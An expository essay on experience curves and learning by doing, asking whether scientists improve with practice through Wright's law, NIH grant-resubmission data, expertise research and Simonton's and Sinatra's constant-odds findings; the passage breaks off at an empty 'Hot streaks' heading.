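# Learning by doing and experience curves in scientific research

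## What an experience curve is and what one would mean for research

Learning by doing is a gain in productivity that comes from doing the work itself rather than from separate training or new equipment. Economists know it best from factories, where it tends to follow an experience curve, also called Wright's law. On this curve, the cost or labour time per unit falls by about the same percentage each time a firm doubles the total number of units it has ever made. Scientists, laboratories and research fields also gain experience over decades, but it is much harder to establish whether doing more research makes them more productive. The answer affects when it is worth starting work on a problem that nobody yet understands well.

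### Wright's airframes

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. On ordinary axes the cost dropped steeply and then flattened out. On logarithmic axes it made a nearly straight line. The labour needed for the Nth airframe, as Geanakoplos, in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, restates the result, fell in proportion to N^(−1/3). The general formula is

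C(n) = C(1) · n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) the cost of the nth, and b a constant that sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large n already is. The percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. Wright's exponent of one third gives a learning rate of about 21%, which most writers round to 20%.

For a learning rate of exactly 20%, b is about 0.32. If the first airframe takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200, so three doublings reduce the labour per airframe to about 51% of its starting level. Seven more doublings, to unit 1,024, reduce it to about 11%. Every doubling gives the same percentage reduction, but the first requires only one extra airframe and saves 20,000 hours per unit, while the tenth requires 512 extra airframes and saves about 2,700.

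Estimates for other industries range from a couple of percent to about 30%, and some technologies do not follow the pattern. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of the cost of water electrolysis, gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose costs have risen over time.

Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and proposed three separate explanations for it. The experience curve is a pattern in the data, and learning by doing is one possible cause.

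In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that experience raises productivity because people meet problems as they produce things and learn by solving them. Growth theorists of the 1950s had found that the accumulation of machines could not account for rising incomes, and they attributed the rest to technical progress that simply advanced with time. Arrow called such trends "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they give policymakers nothing to act on. One piece of evidence for his explanation was the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per man-hour rose by close to 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. That compounds to about a third more output per hour from essentially the same plant.

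According to Geanakoplos's summary, Arrow also concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. This is a little hard to square with Wright's airframes, which seemed to show a gain from building more of the same thing. It fits research better, because solving the same problem again would not be research.

### Experience or the calendar

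The main problem with experience curves is that, when cumulative output grows at a steady rate, they predict the same costs as a model in which costs fall by a fixed percentage a year regardless of experience. If cumulative output grows at rate g, so that n(t) = n(0)e^(gt), Wright's formula gives a cost of C(t) = C(0)e^(−bgt), which also falls by a constant percentage every year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, call the two accounts "observationally equivalent" under steady growth. They tested both on 51 products and technologies, and the forecasts tended to be about equally accurate, because cumulative output for most products grows smoothly and exponentially.

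Causation can also run backwards, with falling costs increasing output. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, an essay in the innovation research newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives the example of an imaginary solar industry in which experience has no effect on costs. Instead, costs fall 20% every two years for outside reasons, and each 20% price cut doubles demand. Cumulative output then also doubles every two years, so plotting cost against cumulative output produces a perfect 20% experience curve.

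To separate the two influences, an economist needs a case in which output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War, when orders depended on battlefield need. In one typical case, Ford's M-20 armoured car, monthly production peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per vehicle kept falling. Across 152 series on labour productivity, mostly for aircraft, experience explained about two thirds of the improvement. It explained about 40% of the improvement in unit costs for more than 500 products, and a little under half of the improvement in contract prices.

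Learning by doing is real in factories, but a raw experience curve overstates it, by a factor of about two in much of this data. Even the wartime estimates lean high, because they would count the effects of research spending, or of anything else that grows with output, as effects of experience. They also come from the mass production of largely fixed designs, which is very different from research.

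Firms can also forget what they have learned. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) found that the labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner went back up after output dropped. Wright's formula doesn't allow for this, because it has labour per unit fall as cumulative output grows, and cumulative output can only rise. Benkard concluded that the firm had lost part of its accumulated experience, and that what it learned on one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next. Lafond and colleagues allowed for forgetting in their wartime data by assuming that a fraction of past experience was lost each month. With this change, experience tended to account for less of the decline in cost, though the fit hardly improved.

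How much an organisation forgets presumably depends on where it keeps what it knows. What's New Under the Sun describes a car assembly plant where a second shift started work midway through the year and, after a week's training, matched the first shift's defect rate on its first full day. The learning was in the plant's procedures, so the new workers did not have to acquire it again themselves. Much of what an experienced scientist knows is probably harder to write into a procedure.

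### Why research is a harder case

Hours per paper is a poor analogue of hours per airframe because the unit of output changes along with the worker. Airframe 200 is much the same as airframe 100, but a scientist's twentieth paper may be a short note and the twenty-first may report six years of fieldwork. Manufacturing has a mild version of this problem. According to research that Lafond and colleagues review, the Indian industrial sectors that spent most on research and development tended to have unit costs that rose with experience, perhaps because the effort went into better products instead of cheaper ones. The problem is greater in scientific research, where nearly all the effort goes into making a different product.

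Success in research is also rare and recognized late, whereas a car plant can count its defects the same day. Suppose a scientist writes 50 papers, and experience raises the chance of a major success from 4% per paper in the first 25 to 6% in the last 25. That 50% improvement raises the expected number of successes from 1.0 to 1.5, a difference no one could detect in a single career. The delay in feedback may slow learning as well as its measurement, since a researcher who finds out after ten years that a project was a dead end has worked for ten years without that correction.

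Researchers may also find the easiest results first. Young (1993), in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, argued that there is a finite amount to learn about any production process, and that progress is quick at first, slows as the process nears its physical limits, and may stop until somebody invents a new process. In a study of British steel rails that Young cites, experience had no detectable effect in the last 25 of 50 years. Research topics may be exhausted in a similar way, and economists have reported falling research productivity in several whole fields. If researchers are getting better while the remaining problems get harder, their output could stay flat despite real learning. In a young field, a run of easy discoveries could be mistaken for growing skill.

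Fitting a curve to the output of scientists would not resolve this. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, defines a learner's level as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered. When all situations are equally common, the learning curve is exponential. When a few are common and a long tail of others are rare, it is a power law, like Wright's. The curve's shape therefore depends mainly on the mix of situations and reveals little about how the learner learns. Novikov acknowledges that the model also leaves out transfer, the share of skill gained on one topic that remains useful on another. That omission may be tolerable for a factory, but research problems are new more or less by definition, so transfer is most of what experience could offer a researcher.

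### What might improve, and how to measure it

A claim that researchers learn by doing could mean four things. The first, and the closest to Wright's case, is that they work faster. For example, an experienced biologist may set up in a week an assay that once took a month. The second is that their papers get better, even if the pace stays the same. The third is that they get better at judging which problems and experiments are worth doing, which scientists often call research taste. This could matter more than the first two, because answering a pointless question faster does not make it worth answering. The fourth is that a whole field becomes more efficient, so that the same number of researcher-years yields more knowledge. This may not happen even if every researcher improves, because the subject may be getting harder at the same time. A field can also become more efficient without its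 members improving, if newcomers start from what their predecessors worked out.

The usual measures capture these unevenly. Paper counts come closest to measuring speed. They are easy to collect but give a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. They also rise when scientists split results into smaller pieces or add co-authors to each paper, neither of which requires research skill.

Citations are some indication of a paper's quality, or at least of its use. They take years to accumulate, and their typical number differs widely between fields. Well-known researchers may be cited for reasons unrelated to the paper itself. Citations also reflect what other researchers found useful at the time, so a paper can collect hundreds in a line of work that the field later abandons.

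The hit rate avoids some of these problems. It is the share of a researcher's papers that reach a set level of impact, usually the top 5% by citations in their field and year. Comparing each paper only with its contemporaries removes the general growth in citations, and using a share removes the effect of writing more. But 5% of a field's papers land in its top 5% every year, whether the field is flourishing or stagnant, so the hit rate cannot show a whole field learning. It also does not separate a researcher's taste from their execution.

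### Three other reasons for a gain

If the measures do improve with experience, learning is only one possible explanation. Another is selective attrition, in which weaker researchers leave, so those still publishing late in their careers look better on average. For example, if 100 young scientists publish at the same rate, and half have a 2% chance of a hit per paper while the other half have a 10% chance, their average hit rate is 6%. If 40 of the weaker half then leave the profession, the average among those who remain is 8.7%, even if no one ever improves. What's New Under the Sun describes a similar effect in technologies, where those that never became cheap are forgotten and the ones left to study are those whose costs fell.

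The effect of more resources can also be mistaken for learning. Senior scientists usually have more students, more money and better equipment than they had at thirty, and their names go on papers that other people largely wrote. American yards built Liberty cargo ships in great numbers during the Second World War, and economists long treated the fall in labour per ship as a classic case of learning by doing. Lafond and colleagues report that Peter Thompson later collected better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the gain came from additional capital.

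The remaining explanation is change over time. As journals multiply, teams grow and methods spread, output rises even for scientists who have learned nothing themselves. The problem from Wright's curves is worse for careers, because every scientist gains exactly one year of seniority per calendar year. No study of a single career can therefore separate the effect of seniority from that of calendar time. Comparing scientists who started at different dates helps if the generations were otherwise alike, which is doubtful because the number of people entering science has changed so much.

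### If early work teaches

These distinctions are useful when researchers must start before they know which problems matter. AI safety, the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, is an example, because much of its early work concerned systems that did not yet exist. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the value of such work is hard to judge far in advance. Some of it will prove misdirected, meaning that its problem or method turns out to be irrelevant to its goal.

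Two years spent on such a project have some value, even if the results have none, when they teach the researcher to work faster or choose better problems. How much value depends on whether the skill carries over to the problem that does matter and lasts until the researcher works on it. It also depends on the alternative, because the researcher would have learned on a better-aimed project too.

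## The view that practice makes researchers better

A misdirected project can have value as training only if doing research trains people. The case for this is that scientists learn from feedback. They keep protocols that work and rewrite only the parts of a paper that reviewers object to. After enough rounds of this, they have a stock of working methods and a sense of what usually goes wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to write it down, so a newcomer may follow the same written protocol and still fail.

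Research taste could grow in the same way. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts Herbert Simon's account of expert intuition as recognition, in which a familiar cue brings the answer back from memory. Strong chess players quickly see the promising moves in a position, while mediocre players often never consider the best one. Masters are thought to know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, built up over a decade of serious play. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, and some of their cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. On this view, an experienced researcher who picks two experiments from a list of ten is relying on much the same kind of recognition, learned from seeing how dozens of similar experiments turned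 out.

### A model of trying again

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, turned the idea of keeping what worked and repairing what did not into a mathematical model. They treat each attempt, such as an application for a research grant, as a bundle of separate components, which for a grant include the budget, the preliminary data and the applicant's biographical sketch. Each component has a score between 0 and 1. To make the next attempt, the applicant goes through the components and either makes a new version of each or reuses the best version from the last k attempts. The chance of making a new version is

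p = (1 − x*)^α

where x* is the score of the best remembered version and α is a positive constant. The worse the old version, the more likely the applicant is to replace it. With α = 0.6, an applicant remakes a component that scored 0.5 about two thirds of the time, and one that scored 0.99 about 6% of the time. A new version takes one unit of time and gets a random score, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, so it may well be worse than the old one. Reuse takes no time and keeps the old score.

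If k = 0, the applicant remembers nothing and starts from scratch every time. The average score stays at 0.5 and the tenth attempt takes as long as the first, so success is a matter of luck. An applicant who remembers every attempt never loses a good version, so scores rise and there is less to redo each time.

Between these extremes, the model has a threshold, so improvement doesn't grow gradually with memory. For example, when α = 0.6 and a component has reached a score of 0.99, an applicant who remembers only the last attempt loses this version the first time they remake it and do worse, which takes about 16 attempts on average. An applicant who remembers two attempts has to remake the component twice in a row to lose it, which has a chance of about 1 in 250. For one who remembers three, the chance is about 1 in 4,000.

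In general, write z for the gap 1 − x* between the best version and a perfect score. The applicant loses the version with probability of about z^(kα) per attempt, so it survives for about z^(−kα) attempts. Since new scores fall evenly between 0 and 1, the average survival time is the integral of z^(−kα) from 0 to 1. That integral is finite if kα is below 1 and infinite otherwise, which puts the threshold at

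k* = 1/α

Below k*, applicants lose good versions about as fast as they make them. Yin and colleagues call this the stagnation region, because quality may rise a little over the first few attempts but then levels off. Above k*, in the progression region, some good versions last indefinitely and the time needed for the nth attempt falls in proportion to n^(−γ), which is Wright's law applied to attempts instead of airframes.

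The exponent γ stops rising once k reaches k* + 1. An applicant can also replace a good version with a better one, and for the component at 0.99 the chance of this is about 1 in 1,600 per attempt. With a memory of two attempts, the applicant is more likely to lose the version than to beat it. With a memory of three, the reverse is true, and remembering more adds nothing to the long-run rate of improvement. Yin and colleagues derive γ = 1 − k*/k between the two thresholds and γ = α/(α + 1) above both. For α = 0.6, k* is about 1.7 and the results are:

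| Attempts remembered (k) | Exponent γ | Fall in time per attempt with each doubling of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.167 | 11% |
| 3 or more | 0.375 | 23% |

The 23% is close to Wright's figure for airframes, but the match means little because Yin and colleagues simply chose α = 0.6 for their simulations. The gap between the average score and a perfect one also shrinks by 23% per doubling, so attempts get better as well as faster.

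The model has a threshold in how many past attempts an applicant looks back at. Two applicants with the same talent and nearly the same habits can end up far apart because one looks back at only the last attempt and the other at the last two or three. The first applicant stagnates despite remaking more components and spending more time on each attempt.

### The test on grant applications

Testing the model requires a record of failures, and journals mostly publish successes. Yin and colleagues obtained all 776,721 applications that 139,091 investigators submitted for the R01, the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), between 1985 and 2015. They ran the same tests on startup founders and terrorist organisations, with broadly similar results. *Nature*'s copy of the paper carries a notice of amendments, so exact figures are worth checking against it.

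NIH review panels give a percentile rank to the applications they discuss, which were a little over half of the total. In runs of failures that ended in a grant, the last failed application scored higher than the first, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (P ≈ 10^−8). The gain was probably not large, though. If scores were spread evenly over the top half of the scale, that P-value with about 5,000 applications on each side would correspond to a gain of roughly 1.6 percentile points. The true gain may have been bigger, because 5,966 of the last failures had scores, compared with 4,872 of the first. More of the later applications seem to have reached panel discussion, and the extra ones were presumably near the cut-off and lowered the average for the last failures.

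Yin and colleagues found that long runs of failure were more common than chance predicts. If every application had the same chance of success, long runs would become exponentially rare, and learning from failure should make them rarer still. They explain the excess with a model in which applicants reuse components of earlier applications. An applicant who keeps a decent but inadequate version of a component changes less each time, and so has fewer chances to find the version that would win. In the simplest form of the model, with the exponent measured from the NIH data, the chance of success on the next application after eight failures is a little under half the chance after one failure.

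A mixture of strong and weak applicants would also produce long runs, even without learning or reuse. Yin and colleagues checked this and found that first scores were only weakly related to run length. Long runs also remained more common than chance predicts among applicants with similar first scores.

Yin and colleagues compared investigators who eventually won a grant with those who failed and did not apply again for at least five years. The two groups had failed about equally often before their last attempt. Among investigators with at least five failures, first applications scored about the same in both groups (P = 0.90). By the second application, the eventual winners were ahead and had improved on their own first scores, while the others had not. The evidence for this early difference is weak, since the P-values for the gap and for the winners' improvement were both only just below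 0.05. When they counted people as having given up after three years without applying instead of five, the P-value for the winners' improvement rose to 0.07. The gap was much clearer by halfway through the run of applications.

The groups differed more clearly in timing. The time between the winners' failures fell by about 22% with each doubling of attempts (an exponent of 0.361), while the time between the others' failures had no significant trend after the second failure. Using only the timing of the first three failures, a simple statistical model could identify the eventual winner in a pair with one person from each group about 70% of the time.

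### Better applications or better researchers

These results are good evidence that some people learn to win grants, but weaker evidence that those people became better researchers. Preparing an application involves some research, such as collecting preliminary data, but it also involves writing a budget and a biographical sketch, and applicants can learn what review panels like to read. Yin and colleagues cite studies in which projects with better percentile scores tended to be more successful, so the scores do measure something about the science. But because those studies compare different projects, they cannot establish that an investigator whose score improves from one application to the next has improved at anything except writing applications.

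The comparison also groups people by whether they eventually won, which could make winners appear to have improved even if nobody learned anything. If the quality of everyone's applications drifted up and down at random, those who happened to drift upward would tend to win, and the others would tend to give up. Yin and colleagues consider random walks of this kind and reply that eventual winners would then have started out ahead, which they did not. This is a reasonable answer, but the losing group had only 145 scored first applications, so a gap of two or three percentile points could have gone undetected.

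Any comparison of first and second attempts leaves out people who never applied again after a first rejection. Some of those the study counts as having given up may have found funding elsewhere or changed jobs. The improvement from trying again is therefore known only for people who reapplied to the NIH, and they may have been the ones with the most to gain from it.

Speed is an even less direct sign of skill. Investigators whose earlier papers had more citations sped up faster, even after Yin and colleagues controlled for past grants. Men's exponent was 0.14 higher than women's, a big difference when the average is about 0.35. Yin and colleagues suggest that recognition and resources may explain the link with citations, and that institutions probably account for part of the gap between men and women. A well-known investigator with a large laboratory can produce the next application sooner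 without having learned more from the last one. Nobody can observe k in an individual, so the claim that the winners had longer memories is an inference from their speed.

Another check supports the idea that winners kept and repaired their work. Yin and colleagues used software to assign standard medical subject terms to the abstracts of applications made after 2008. The number of new terms that winners introduced fell from one application to the next, at nearly the same rate as the time between applications did. The winners were apparently refining a project rather than starting afresh. The abstracts did not go back far enough to run the same check on those who gave up, so it remains unclear whether refinement set the winners apart. The result also gives little indication of what would happen if an investigator had to abandon the project.

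### When experience produces skill

When Yin and colleagues removed evaluation from their model, applicants remembered their past versions but reused them without regard to their scores. The average score then stayed at 0.5 however many attempts an applicant made, so in this model memory helps only applicants who can tell which of their attempts were good.

Kahneman and Klein reached a similar conclusion from studies of professional judgement. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied the successes of people like fire commanders. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, state the second condition more strictly, saying that people need immediate and accurate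 feedback.

The professions in which experience seems to improve performance fit this account fairly well. Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, astronomers, physicists and mathematicians, among others. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. The presence of astronomers, physicists and mathematicians in the first group gives the practice view some support, although a physicist can be an expert without knowing which problem in physics to work on next.

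Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is patchy. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. A study that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1971 found a similar gap in researchers. They asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would include in various psychological studies. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, ignoring rules they knew. Years of running studies had not corrected the error, perhaps because researchers often don't realize that a study was too small. They see only an unclear or misleading result, which they can blame on the hypothesis.

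Experience can also make people worse. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for settings where people learn the wrong lessons from feedback. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he was infecting them. Every new case made him more confident. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so people cannot tell from how sure they feel whether their experience has misled them.

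### Practice hours

The best-known evidence that practice produces skill comes from research on deliberate practice, the psychologist Anders Ericsson's term for structured activities people do specifically to improve. In a 1993 study, Ericsson and two colleagues asked young violinists how much they had practised. By age 20, the best group had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, a good group for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600.

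The relationship is weaker across a wider range of activities. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) combined 88 studies of about 11,000 people. Hours of deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. The figure was 24% for predictable activities such as running and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. One would expect this gap from Kahneman and Klein's first condition.

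The figure for professions is weak evidence against the idea that researchers improve with practice, because it is very uncertain. It comes from seven estimates covering 321 people, and their average correlation of 0.05 is compatible with anything from about −0.15 to 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 would mean that practice explained about 6% of the variation in performance. These percentages also describe differences between people, not how much any one person gains. If every surgeon in a sample has operated for 10,000 hours, hours will explain almost none of the variation among them, even though none of them could have operated without practice.

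Ericsson argued that such studies count the wrong hours. Ericsson (2016) complained that a later analysis of sport by Macnamara's team, which searched for studies in the same way, left out two estimates of individual training led by a coach, which had correlations of 0.87 and 0.92 with athletes' performance. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) later questioned, in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, whether Ericsson's view is viable as testable science.

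High correlations between practice and performance are hard to interpret because people stop doing what they are bad at, as the psychologist Robert Sternberg pointed out in 1996. Long hours of practice may therefore be a sign of ability as well as a cause of it. Selective attrition causes the same difficulty in studies of scientists.

Even if Ericsson is right, his work may not show that researchers improve by doing research, because deliberate practice is closer to separate training than to learning by doing. A violinist can repeat a difficult passage forty times in an afternoon with a teacher listening. Researchers probably do little like this. They run the experiment a project needs, usually without a coach, and move on when it works.

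### How well research meets the conditions

Feedback in research varies greatly by skill and is best for technique. A biologist learns within days whether an assay worked, a programmer learns within minutes whether the code runs, and a mathematician can often find the broken step in a proof by checking it. The materials behave in regular ways, and the same kinds of problems come up often enough to learn from, so both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold. That is good reason to expect people to get faster and more reliable at this work with practice.

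Researchers get slower and poorer feedback on papers and grant applications. Reviewers take months and often disagree, but they usually give reasons, and authors can fix what reviewers object to and try again. Yin and colleagues modelled a similar situation, and the NIH data suggest that a fair number of people improve under these conditions.

Researchers get the least feedback on their judgement about what to work on. A researcher may choose a few dozen substantial projects in a career, while a serious chess player finishes that many games in a month or two. The outcome of each choice comes late, after many other things have affected it, and in AI safety it may come even later. Researchers also don't see how the projects they rejected would have turned out, so someone whose project produced a decent paper can't know whether an alternative would have produced a great one.

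Learning taste is still possible. In an extension of their model, Yin and colleagues allowed applicants to be unsure which of their past versions was best. A parameter δ sets how strongly applicants favour better versions, from no preference when δ = 0 to always choosing the best when δ is infinite. With α = 0.6 and a memory of three attempts, progress requires δ above 0.2. At that level, an applicant is only about twice as likely to reuse a version scoring 0.99 as one scoring 0.5. The required δ falls as memory lengthens, so an applicant who remembers many attempts can progress with only a slight ability to tell good work from bad. This is a reason for researchers to keep records of past choices and how they turned out, and to learn from other people's projects as well as their own.

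However, the extension assumes that feedback is noisy but unbiased, so that better versions always have at least a slightly higher chance of reuse. This assumption may fail in research when colleagues reward work for being fashionable. A researcher whose papers on a popular but mistaken approach win grants and citations gets feedback that is clear, frequent and consistent but misleading. Like the typhoid doctor, this researcher would grow more confident with every success, and more years of the same experience would not correct the mistake.

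## The view that practice adds attempts but not ability

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has argued since the 1970s that practice does not improve creative people's odds of success. Under his constant-odds rule, each paper a scientist writes has the same chance of being a major success, whether it comes early or late in the career. Scientists who write more papers have more successes, and have most of them in their busiest years, because they make more attempts. One would expect roughly this pattern if researchers get too little feedback on their choice of problems to learn from it.

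### Simonton's evidence

For a 1977 study, Simonton divided the lives of 10 classical composers into five-year periods and counted the major and minor works in each. The composers tended to write more major works in periods when they wrote more works overall. In 1985 he studied 10 psychologists who had won an award for distinguished scientific contributions. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own work, that the share of their publications that became major contributions, judging by citations, stayed the same as they aged. It did not rise with expertise, fall as youthful enthusiasm faded or peak at a certain age. Ten careers are too few to rule out a gradual rise.

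Simonton (2000), in *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, gave several reasons why creators might fail to learn from experience. A novelist cannot repeat a successful novel the way a gymnast can repeat a winning routine, because new work has to be original, though not so original that nobody understands it. Its success depends on many qualities that affect one another, and people are bad at working out how such qualities combine from a handful of cases. Audiences mostly tell creators whether they liked a work, and rarely why. Critics disagree, and their standards change over time.

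The same paper tested the idea on 911 operas by 59 composers. Composers who had written many operas in a genre tended to do slightly worse with their next one in it. The total number of compositions of all kinds had a small positive relationship with success. No single measure of experience explained more than about 4% of the variation, and together they explained between 14% and 20%. These correlations mix differences between composers with changes within a career, so a few prolific composers of unsuccessful operas could produce the negative result even if no composer got worse. Still, the results give little support to the idea that composers get better at operas by writing more of them.

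### Shuffling careers

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) tested the rule on far more people in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. The main analysis covered the 2,887 whose papers there spanned at least 20 years, with at least 10 papers in total and at least one every five years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations over its first ten years, then identified each physicist's most cited paper.

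Most of these physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. This could be because scientists are at their best when young or in mid-career, or because they write most of their papers then. To separate the two explanations, Sinatra and colleagues kept the date of every paper and randomly reassigned each physicist's citation counts among that physicist's own papers. The shuffling preserves each career's busy and quiet years and its mixture of hits and failures, but removes any effect of experience on quality.

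The timing of the best paper had practically the same distribution in the real and shuffled careers (P = 0.70), and in the real careers the best paper was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. Citations did not build up before the best paper, and they were no higher after it. The result held for careers of different lengths and decades, for single-author papers, and in biology, chemistry, cognitive science, ecology, economics and neuroscience.

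Suppose a scientist writes 50 papers. If each has the same 2% chance of being the best, the best will be among the last 25 papers 50% of the time. If the chance instead rose in proportion to a paper's position, the 50th paper would be 50 times as likely as the first to be the best, and the best would be among the last 25 about 75% of the time (the positions from 26 to 50 add up to 950, out of 1,275 for all 50). The chance might also rise more slowly, by 25% with each doubling of the number of papers written, which corresponds to a 20% learning rate in a factory.

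| How the odds change over 50 papers | Chance that paper 1 is the best | Chance that paper 50 is the best | Chance that the best is in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Up 25% with each doubling | 0.7% | 2.6% | 60% |
| In proportion to position | 0.1% | 3.9% | 75% |

In a sample of 2,887 careers, chance would typically move the last figure by only about one percentage point, so a rise to 60% would have been obvious. As a group, these physicists were not getting better at producing their most cited work, even at the modest rate at which a typical factory improves.

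*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the rule also holds outside science, for people such as film directors and musicians. Stanley Kubrick made his highest-impact film 30 years into his career, while Michael Jackson had his biggest hit much earlier in his. University faculty are an exception in the years around the date they receive tenure. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the timing of their most cited paper within those years was not random, though it was random in every comparison group, including scientists outside universities. Incentives may be able to shift when scientists do their best work, even if practice does not.

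### A stable factor times luck

Sinatra and colleagues then asked whether scientists differ in anything except the number of papers they write. They first tried a model in which every paper by every scientist draws its impact from the same distribution. This gave the right random timing, but it did not fit the relationship between the number of papers scientists wrote and the impact of their best one. It also failed to explain why scientists whose other papers did well tended to have better best papers. They therefore gave each scientist a fixed personal factor:

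impact = Q × p

Here p is the potential of the project, which is a matter of luck, and Q measures how well the scientist turns projects into cited papers. Everyone draws p from the same log-normal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The estimate of Q is the average logarithm of a scientist's citation counts minus the average logarithm of p, converted back from logarithms. Because of the logarithms, one very highly cited paper has little effect on Q. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5. A typical paper by the first would get about 25 citations, and a typical paper by the last about 4.

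Luck varies more than Q does. A physicist one standard deviation above average in Q gets about 1.6 times as many citations for the same project, while a project one standard deviation above average in luck gets about 2.6 times as many. About four fifths of the variation in the logarithm of citations comes from luck. Writing more papers adds the most citations to a scientist's best paper when the scientist has a high Q. According to the model, the best of 100 papers by a scientist with a Q of 1.2 would get about 30 citations, and writing twice as many papers would add only about seven. For a scientist with a Q of 10, the best of 100 would get about 250 citations, and doubling the output would add more than 50.

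If practice made researchers better, Q should rise over a career. Sinatra and colleagues calculated Q separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of them, the difference was no bigger than shuffling the order of their papers would produce. This test could miss large changes, because an estimate of Q from 25 papers is so rough that one physicist's Q could rise by half without standing out from the noise. The timing of best papers is a more sensitive test. If everyone's Q rose by 20% between the two halves, the best of 50 papers would fall in the second half about 60% of the time, instead of 50%.

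These results may be compatible with the improvement Yin and colleagues found in grant applications. Those applicants mostly refined one project, whereas a new paper usually starts from a new idea. A scientist could get better at revising a rejected proposal without getting better at finding new subjects.

### What constant odds leave open

Scientists could still learn to work faster. Sinatra and colleagues found that the total number of papers a physicist had written, N, grew roughly as a power of career length, t^γ. The exponent γ averaged 2.05 for physicists whose best paper was in the top 5% and 1.55 for those whose best paper was in the bottom 20%. This implies an experience curve of Wright's kind, in which the time per paper falls in proportion to N^(1/γ − 1). With each doubling of papers, the time per paper falls by about 30% for the first group and 22% for the second.

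Some of this gain may be learning by doing, and some may come from the larger groups that senior physicists run. Either way, a scientist who publishes more papers per year at 45 than at 30 can have more hits per year, even if the odds for each paper are the same.

Q could also include skill that scientists gained before they started publishing. The constant-odds rule covers only published careers, and physicists have usually trained for years before those begin. Simonton mentions a study of 76 classical composers, who typically composed for about a decade before writing their first masterwork. This suggests there is a lot to learn at first. Sinatra and colleagues could have missed a similar early rise, because they compared long runs of papers, and a quick gain over the first few would have changed the average little. However, Simonton also found that the most eminent composers needed less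 preparation than the others, so the length of practice cannot fully explain who succeeds.

Dropout from academia may also hide some learning. Sinatra and colleagues found that scientists whose first 10 papers had more impact were slightly more likely to stay. Some of that early impact will have been luck, so those who stayed will tend to have been lucky early on. This makes their early papers look better, which would partly mask a real improvement later. The effect is probably small. The result also held when Sinatra and colleagues dropped the filters and included all scientists, though those who leave after a few papers have little room to show improvement.

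Q may not measure ability at all. Sinatra and colleagues tested career length, decade and the effect of collaborators, but found no simple explanation for why Q differs between scientists. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model with random citation copying could produce the same findings. Earlier studies of misprints in reference lists had suggested that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' lists, so papers that already have citations tend to get more. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) interprets a similar stable factor among software developers as an advantage of position. It also mentions research in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. If Q mostly reflects this sort of advantage, it could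 stay constant while a scientist's skill improved.

Even for citations, the rule covers only a scientist's best papers. Clancy's *Age and the Impact of Innovations* describes a study of about 7 million biomedical papers in which scientists' papers from the start of their careers earned 50% to 65% more citations than those from the end. That seems incompatible with constant odds. Clancy's explanation is that scientists produce about as many good papers in mid-career as when they were young, but also more weak papers, which lower the average. After about 25 years, both their output and the citations to their best papers fell sharply.

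Finally, citations might not reflect the most important improvement. A researcher could get better at picking problems that help with a practical goal without attracting more citations. If the remaining problems are harder, that could also cancel out other gains.

### Hot streaks

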